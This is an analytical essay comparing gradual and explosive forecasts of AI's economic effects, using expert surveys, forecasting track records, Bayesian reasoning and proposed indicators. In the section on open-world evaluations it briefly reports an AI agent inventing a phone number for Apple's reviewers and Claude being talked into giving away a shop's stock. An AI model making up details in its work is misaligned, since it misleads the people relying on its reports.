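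Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine different things when they read the description of rapid progress. They think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

Cunningham and Karger may both be right about the people they studied. Published forecasts, which include the most extreme views, assume very different kinds of AI, while ordinary economists mostly expect modest effects from any kind. The two camps disagree about both how capable AI will become and how much it will affect growth. The San Francisco camp expects superintelligence by about 2031 and growth of 20% soon after. The typical economist doubts that superintelligence will arrive by then, and would not expect 20% growth even if it did.

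### Differences within each group

An expert's profession is a weak predictor of their forecast. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%, as did the middle half of AI experts. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, while another quarter expected 3.1% or less. That gap of about seven percentage points is nearly four times the difference between the median AI expert and the median economist.

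The two camps are therefore better understood as sets of beliefs than as professions. Many people who work on AI expect its economic effects to be gradual, and some economists expect growth well above the historical norm. But the survey included only 27 people from AI companies, sampled at random from research and engineering staff, so it can't show the beliefs of the companies' leaders, who have made most of the San Francisco predictions that journalists report.

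### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran most of the survey by Karger and colleagues, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 with 339 experts. LEAP asks many of the same people for new forecasts about once a month. In February 2026 the panelists answered a shorter version of the economic survey.

| Median forecast | Economic survey | LEAP |
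|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress, economists | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of rapid progress, AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 if progress is rapid, economists | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 if progress is rapid, AI experts | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Compared with respondents to the other survey, LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely but expected no more growth from it. The panel answered later than most of those respondents, so the higher probability may reflect a change of opinion. It may also reflect the panel's makeup, since it included more economists who specialise in AI.

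The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May that rate AI on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040 and a 35% chance that it would be higher. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

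Experts still expected human-level AI much later than proponents of the San Francisco Consensus do. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive this century, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the typical expert would give AGI even odds of arriving by about 2057.

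These answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but in February the panel's median expert gave a 20% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which would include robots that can work in any factory. The AGI definition is stricter in some ways, but the nine-year difference suggests that a question's wording greatly affects the answer.

LEAP has since moved on to the risks and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panelists expected rapid progress to add about ten years to life expectancy. If they are right, much of AI's benefit could be longer lives, which GDP doesn't count.

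### "We Must Act Now"

The open letter "We Must Act Now", published in July 2026, shows how much people from both camps can agree on. Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists organised it, and Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) prints it in full. The letter opens with a sentence about AI becoming much more powerful within ten years, then says this could bring "an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. It ends by calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

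The letter had nearly 2,000 signatures two days after it came out. The economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen signed it. So did Eric Schmidt, who named the San Francisco Consensus, and Daron Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is among the lowest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that it was "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies.

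As Axios points out, the organisers got so many signatures by keeping the letter short and vague. It gives no growth rate, and its predictions are hedged with "may" or "could". An economist who sees a 14% chance of rapid progress and expects 2.5% growth could sign it without contradiction. The letter is good evidence that many economists take the San Francisco scenario seriously, but not that they expect it.

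Acemoglu signed because he thinks the pursuit of AGI is an attempt to replace people in meaningful work, and believes AI should help workers instead. This worry has little to do with growth, so it is compatible with his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, accepts that AI could have large effects but rejects the call to act. "You must be kidding," he wrote, asking how policymakers could steer a technology before they knew what it would do. On a Cato Institute podcast he gave his reasons at greater length:

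1. Long-run growth has been remarkably stable, and even the biggest inventions never raised it to 10 or 15% a year.
2. New technologies have always created jobs as well as destroying them. By his recollection, about 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month and slightly more find one.
3. Economists who want regulation should first show that a market is failing, and the letter doesn't try to.
4. Governments can respond to problems when they appear. Acting on vague fears, as he thinks they did with nuclear power, can hold back a useful technology for a generation.

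The fourth argument depends on the first. Governments will have time to see what is happening and respond if AI changes the economy over thirty years, but they may not if it takes three, because passing a law and setting up an agency can take that long. Cochrane's advice is therefore sensible if the Washington Consensus is right, but a poor guide to preparing in case the consensus is wrong.

About 72% of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Only 14% supported a government guarantee of a job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public.

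### Individual forecasts and changes of mind

Forecast dates for advances in AI's abilities have mostly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. In mid-2026, the "AI 2027" team also moved its dates slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

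Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular with AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. The prediction for every field therefore assumes that AI's skill at mathematics will carry over to work that is much harder to check.

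Ege Erdil has not moved as far. In a debate on Patel's podcast later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. Erdil is GATE's lead author and co-wrote one of the main arguments for explosive growth, so someone can accept the economics of the San Francisco Consensus and still think its dates are about a decade too early.

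In his best-known economic forecast, Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. Cochrane put the rate at 4.1% in the summer of 2026, so it would have to more than double by the middle of 2030 to reach even 10%, which would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work. The economists in the survey expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. People who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could displace many workers without Amodei's forecast coming true.

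### How much the forecasts are worth

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey and people who weren't.

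Respondents had little financial reason to be accurate. They earned up to $100 an hour, and the prizes went to the best explanations, since nobody will know the growth rate of the late 2040s for more than twenty years. AI executives can help their companies raise money by forecasting rapid progress, but warning of mass unemployment can also invite regulation, so self-interest doesn't clearly explain Amodei's forecast.

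Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Starting from the historical average is usually good practice, and it would have worked well for American growth for more than a century. But it is the wrong method for predicting a break in the trend, and the two camps disagree about whether AI will cause one. Showing the charts to a random half of the respondents would reveal how much the charts influenced the answers.

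In its first report, LEAP wrongly said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It later corrected this, as a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if they expected nearly a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario.

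Long-range forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025, and the institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%.

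More recent forecasts have made the same mistake. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved a year after the report. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

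Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on a hacking test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated public attention to AI.

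These errors are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than the typical expert predicts. They are a weaker reason to expect faster economic growth, because economists forecast growth of only about 3.5% even if AI progresses rapidly, and nobody has yet been able to test that forecast. AI companies' revenue is a more direct economic measure, but it can rise a lot without the whole economy growing much faster.

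One of the economists' adoption forecasts already looks too low. They expected workers to use generative AI in 10.1% of working hours in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progress was rapid. The share was 6.3% in 2026 and had been growing by a little under 30% a year. At that pace it would pass 10.1% in 2028 but would still be well short of 24.2% in 2030.

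## Which observations would tell the two views apart

The most useful observations for deciding between the Washington and San Francisco views are much more likely under one view than the other, and come early enough for people to act on them. Ordinary productivity growth and record benchmark scores don't help, because they are likely under both. Growth of 20% a year would distinguish the views, but by then it would be too late to prepare. Over the next few years, the most useful things to watch are probably how much AI speeds up AI research, whether it becomes reliable at unfamiliar practical work, and whether experienced workers start losing their jobs to it.

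### How far one observation should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much an observation should count. It works with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if San Francisco is right ÷ chance of the event if Washington is right)

As an invented example, suppose someone gives the San Francisco view a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an event has a 50% chance of happening by a certain deadline if the San Francisco view is right, but only a 5% chance if the Washington view is right. If the event happens by the deadline, the odds rise tenfold to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If it doesn't, the odds fall by nearly half, because that outcome had a 50% chance under the San Francisco view and a 95% chance under the Washington view. The probability then drops to about 12%.

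The person in this example should give the event a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), so the most likely result is a small shift towards the Washington view. Similarly, for many San Francisco predictions, a success would move opinion towards the San Francisco view much more than a missed deadline would move it away.

One such event would not make the two camps agree. A sceptic who started at 1% would rise only to about 9%, and a believer who started at 80% would fall only to 68% after a missed deadline. Several observations could do more, but only if they are reasonably independent. GDP growth and productivity growth largely measure the same thing, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

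National output would also give little warning. Suppose growth starts at 2% in 2030 and rises by the same factor each year until it reaches 20% in 2035. It would be about 3% in 2031, which is normal for a good year, and 5% in 2032. The acceleration would become clear only about three years before growth reached 20%.

One way to find earlier signals is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes", the short-term indicators, mostly with answers by 2030, that would change their forecasts the most. The project concerned catastrophic risk, but the same method could work for economic growth.

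### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for signals of a singularity in the national accounts. He defined a singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, which is the bottom of San Francisco's range.

His tests depend on whether the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above one. If it is, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy starts to grow about as fast as computing does. If it is below one, the inputs that improve slowly hold growth back.

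The version Nordhaus (2021) published in an economics journal had six tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them and explains why it leaves out the other three.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | In the Stanford tracker? |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | No, hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Yes |
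| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, could go either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | No, no regular data yet |

In 2015, only capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were moving in the direction the San Francisco view predicts. Capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 at that pace. But this projection assumes a constant pace, so it is a poor test of a theory that predicts acceleration.

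Capital's share is more useful as a measure of speed. About 47% of American business output went to something other than workers' pay in the third quarter of 2026. To reach 80% by 2035, that figure would have to rise by more than 3.5 percentage points a year, roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's data. A change that large should be visible before 2035. Nordhaus points out that this test uses money values, so it still works if statisticians misjudge prices or miss improvements in quality.

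The Stanford tracker adds several measures of its own, for a total of 12. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab simulates how each measure might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one above 80% counts as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, the tracker rated six measures as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence" overall.

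Because of this choice of 2010, the "strong" ratings mean less than they seem to. They went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were already rising before generative AI existed and have kept rising since. These trends would be nearly as likely to continue if the Washington view were right as if the San Francisco view were, so their continuation should hardly change anyone's opinion. Faster growth in output or productivity would be harder to explain under the Washington view, but both measures were rated neutral.

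The tracker's most original measure is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital instead of workers, counted along the whole supply chain. If the share were 100%, machines would be making machines without paid human work. The models that predict the fastest growth depend on this loop. So far the share is flat or falling slightly. A rise towards 100% would be very hard to reconcile with the Washington view, although a small rise could just mean that chip companies were charging more.

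### What Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would watch

In August 2026, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz suggested some earlier signals in Money and Banking, as advice to the Federal Reserve's task force on jobs and productivity. They started from the three scenarios in the survey by Karger and colleagues and asked which quantities would differ most across the scenarios by 2030.

Economists expected the scenarios to differ much more in the share of working hours that AI assists and in AI's share of electricity use than in unemployment. Unemployment would be a poor guide, since they expected it to differ little.

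Counting AI-assisted hours leaves out work that AI does alone. Electricity use measures how much computing companies are running, but not whether anyone gains from it, so it would also be high in a data-centre boom that ended in heavy losses.

Firms' plans don't suggest a sudden change in AI adoption. In November 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that, on balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. It would be surprising if far more firms started using AI, but that would be weak evidence of how much they used it.

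Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also recommend watching labour-market flows, the numbers of people moving between jobs, into or out of unemployment, and into or out of the workforce. Suppose firms usually hire 100 people a month and lose 100. If AI leads them to hire only 80, and nervous workers stay put so that only 80 leave, total employment doesn't change, but jobs become harder to find. Data on flows would show the drop in hiring. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz hope that flows might also reveal changes within jobs, but that seems less likely, because someone who does new tasks in the same job isn't counted in any flow.

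Their best proposal is for the Fed to name in advance the evidence that would most change its view of AI, and to report on it regularly. This would make it harder to reinterpret disappointing results afterwards. They suggest tracking costs where firms use AI most, and hiring at those firms. Nobody can now connect the Census Bureau's records of which firms use AI with those firms' prices, staff numbers and output. Connecting them would require three government agencies to combine their data.

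### Why ordinary productivity growth fits both views

The Washington view predicts ordinary productivity growth for now because firms take years to reorganise. The San Francisco view is also consistent with ordinary growth for now, because the largest gains would come only after AI had automated AI research. In the 2025 debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra worried that companies would use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so that most of its effects on the outside world would arrive late and suddenly. Arvind Narayanan expected gradual effects whatever happened inside the companies.

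If ordinary growth in 2026 had a 90% chance under the San Francisco view and a 95% chance under the Washington view, seeing it would lower the probability of the San Francisco view only from the earlier example's 20% to 19%. Money and Banking also warns against treating slow productivity growth as evidence of slow AI progress, partly because of the J-curve.

A few years of faster growth would also be ambiguous, since the computer boom of the 1990s produced faster growth for a few years without leading to explosive growth. Economists are slow to recognise a new trend. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared early estimates of how far the American economy was from its full capacity with today's estimates for the same quarters. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and from 2002 to 2014 every early estimate erred in the same direction. If economists can misjudge the economy's capacity for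 12 years, they could easily miss an extra half a percentage point of growth from AI, though they could not miss growth of 20%.

### What both sides expect before 2029

In November 2025, the team behind "AI 2027" published a joint statement with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and had found none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on several expectations:

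- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- In early 2029, people will probably still do most jobs, and the world will look much as it did in 2025.
- Until "strong AGI" exists, AI will spread gradually, and people who lose one task to it will usually be able to move to another.

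They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They agree that if companies built and deployed it within a decade, AI would not be a normal technology. That would clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But none of the items listed above would help decide between the two groups, because both consider all of them likely or at least unsurprising.

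The statement covers a slower version of the San Francisco view than Eric Schmidt's. The three members of the "AI 2027" team who signed it had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In March 2026, Schmidt reported expectations of superintelligence by 2028 or 2029. An ordinary-looking early 2029 would count heavily against the dates Schmidt reported but very little against the three members' dates.

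Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI-written proofs of famous conjectures appeared about a year after the statement. That forecast was too cautious, though the groups may not have had mathematics in mind. An event that neither group expected is still evidence for the one that thought it more likely, probably San Francisco in this case, but the strength of that evidence can't be measured without probabilities stated in advance.

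### Why benchmark records can't settle it

Both groups expect AI to master most benchmarks soon, so another record is weak evidence for either view. They disagree about what such scores mean for ordinary work. The statement lists ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, among the benchmarks that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

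*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explains how benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Benchmark tasks have to be exactly defined and graded by a program. Developers can then train AI on very similar tasks, so it may do better on the benchmark than on other work. An AI may also fail a benchmark for a trivial reason, such as a website asking it to prove that it is human. Running hundreds of tasks is expensive too, so benchmarks rarely show what AI can do with a large budget and a little help.

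Kapoor and colleagues propose giving an AI one long real-world task and studying closely how it does. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review process. The agent forgot where it had stored some login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to fix one of these mistakes. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved it.

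One success in a test like this shows that AI can do something, but not how often it would succeed. Repeated trials of unfamiliar tasks would be more informative. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a shop that Anthropic and a partner, Andon Labs, let Claude run. The shop lost money at first and later made a profit, but journalists still talked Claude into giving away its stock. An AI that could run many such businesses for years, with customers trying to cheat it, would be much better evidence for the San Francisco view than another exam result.

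In their debate, Cotra described three possible observations, and Narayanan agreed that each would count against his views:

1. AI that trains on games and simulations turns out to be good at open-ended practical tasks.
2. A small team builds an agent that can reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
3. AI companies let AI make broad decisions internally, such as leading teams or spending significant amounts of money.

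Narayanan said the second would be "super convincing" and the third would substantially change his views. These answers are unusually helpful because all three could happen before AI has much effect on GDP. Outsiders could test the second, but testing the third requires the kind of access to the companies that METR had at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

Steve Newman, who writes about AI's progress, published a longer list in early 2025. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow path and a fast one. Newman reasons that if AGI were only a few years away, nearly all the signs of the fast path should appear by the end of 2026. Some clearly have, as AI's reasoning has kept improving and spending on data centres has roughly doubled in a year. Others have not, such as AI that adapts to a workplace like a new employee and so overcomes the usual barriers to adoption.

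Newman's slow path also had AI making researchers only twice as productive by 2035. Cotra estimates from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI already makes them about ten times as productive. Even if that estimate is several times too high, AI research is probably ahead of the slow path, while adoption elsewhere looks much closer to it.

### Eight indicators

The table lists the most useful indicators for testing the two views. Few people in either camp have given figures for these indicators, so most of the predictions are inferences from each camp's general claims. The predictions for the San Francisco view are based on superintelligence by 2031 and economic growth of 20% by 2035.

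| Indicator | What it tests | If Washington is right | If San Francisco is right | Who publishes it | Useful by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | AI's progress | Levels off, with people still in charge | Keeps rising until AI leads the research | METR and Anthropic | 2028 |
| Reliability on unfamiliar real-world tasks | AI's progress | Still needs close supervision after 2030 | Works alone by about 2030 | Kapoor and colleagues | 2030 |
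| Share of working hours AI assists | Economic effect | About 10% in 2030 | At least 24% in 2030, unless AI mostly works alone | St. Louis Fed | 2029 |
| Electricity generation, as a clue to AI's share of its use | Both | Grows slightly faster than before | Grows much faster, year after year | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 2030 |
| Jobs of experienced workers in exposed occupations | Economic effect | Keep pace with other jobs | Fall well behind | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2029 |
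| Capital's share of business output | Economic effect | Rises by half a point a year or less | Rises by several points a year | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2031 |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers | Economic effect | Stays roughly flat | Climbs towards 100% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 2032 |
| Growth in output per hour | Economic effect | 2 to 3% a year | About 5% and rising | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2032 |

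The indicators of AI's progress can't confirm the economic forecast. If AI were leading AI research by 2028 while experienced workers kept their jobs and capital's share of income barely moved, the San Francisco Consensus would be right about the technology, but the argument over weak links would still be open. The economic indicators could also rise for several years without leading to anything like 20% growth if AI research stalled but firms learned to use existing models well.

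Employment among experienced workers is probably the best early economic indicator, because ADP's payroll records appear quickly and already separate workers by age and occupation. It would also show the effect of AI that works alone. In May 2026, Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not do any 2022 job from start to finish. It would be a clear change if firms no longer needed people in even one large occupation.

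### Whether anything could refute either view

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the gradual view is harder to refute than most economists' forecasts. In a 2025 guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". Its core is that AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so people and institutions have many chances to influence them. They say a new breakthrough should not cast doubt on their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

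In this sense, "normal" could describe almost any change that happens slowly enough. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan expects AI to automate larger and larger parts of people's jobs, which few people would call normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions that could prove false. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

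The San Francisco view's claims are bolder, but they often allow many years for the predicted change to happen. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Nothing could refute that forecast before about 2035, although each year without self-improvement should lower confidence in it.

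Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028, according to Thompson. If the chance were 5% on the Washington view and it did not arrive by then, the 20% in the earlier example would fall to about 10%. But people would first have to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. AI already speeds up AI research, which an enthusiast could call self-improvement, but a sceptic could disagree as long as one person was still choosing the experiments.

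In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario and found that AI's measurable progress in 2025 had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. That average can hide the most important prediction, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts notes that, by the team's own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. METR's assessment in autumn 2026 suggests that the speedup has since increased a lot, at least at Anthropic.

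Each camp can also explain away economic data that count against its view. If GDP growth stays low, the San Francisco camp can say that the statistics miss most of what AI produces. The Washington camp can call a rise to 4% growth for a few years a normal boom, like the one in the 1990s. These explanations would be less convincing if each camp said now how much growth, and by what year, would prove it wrong.
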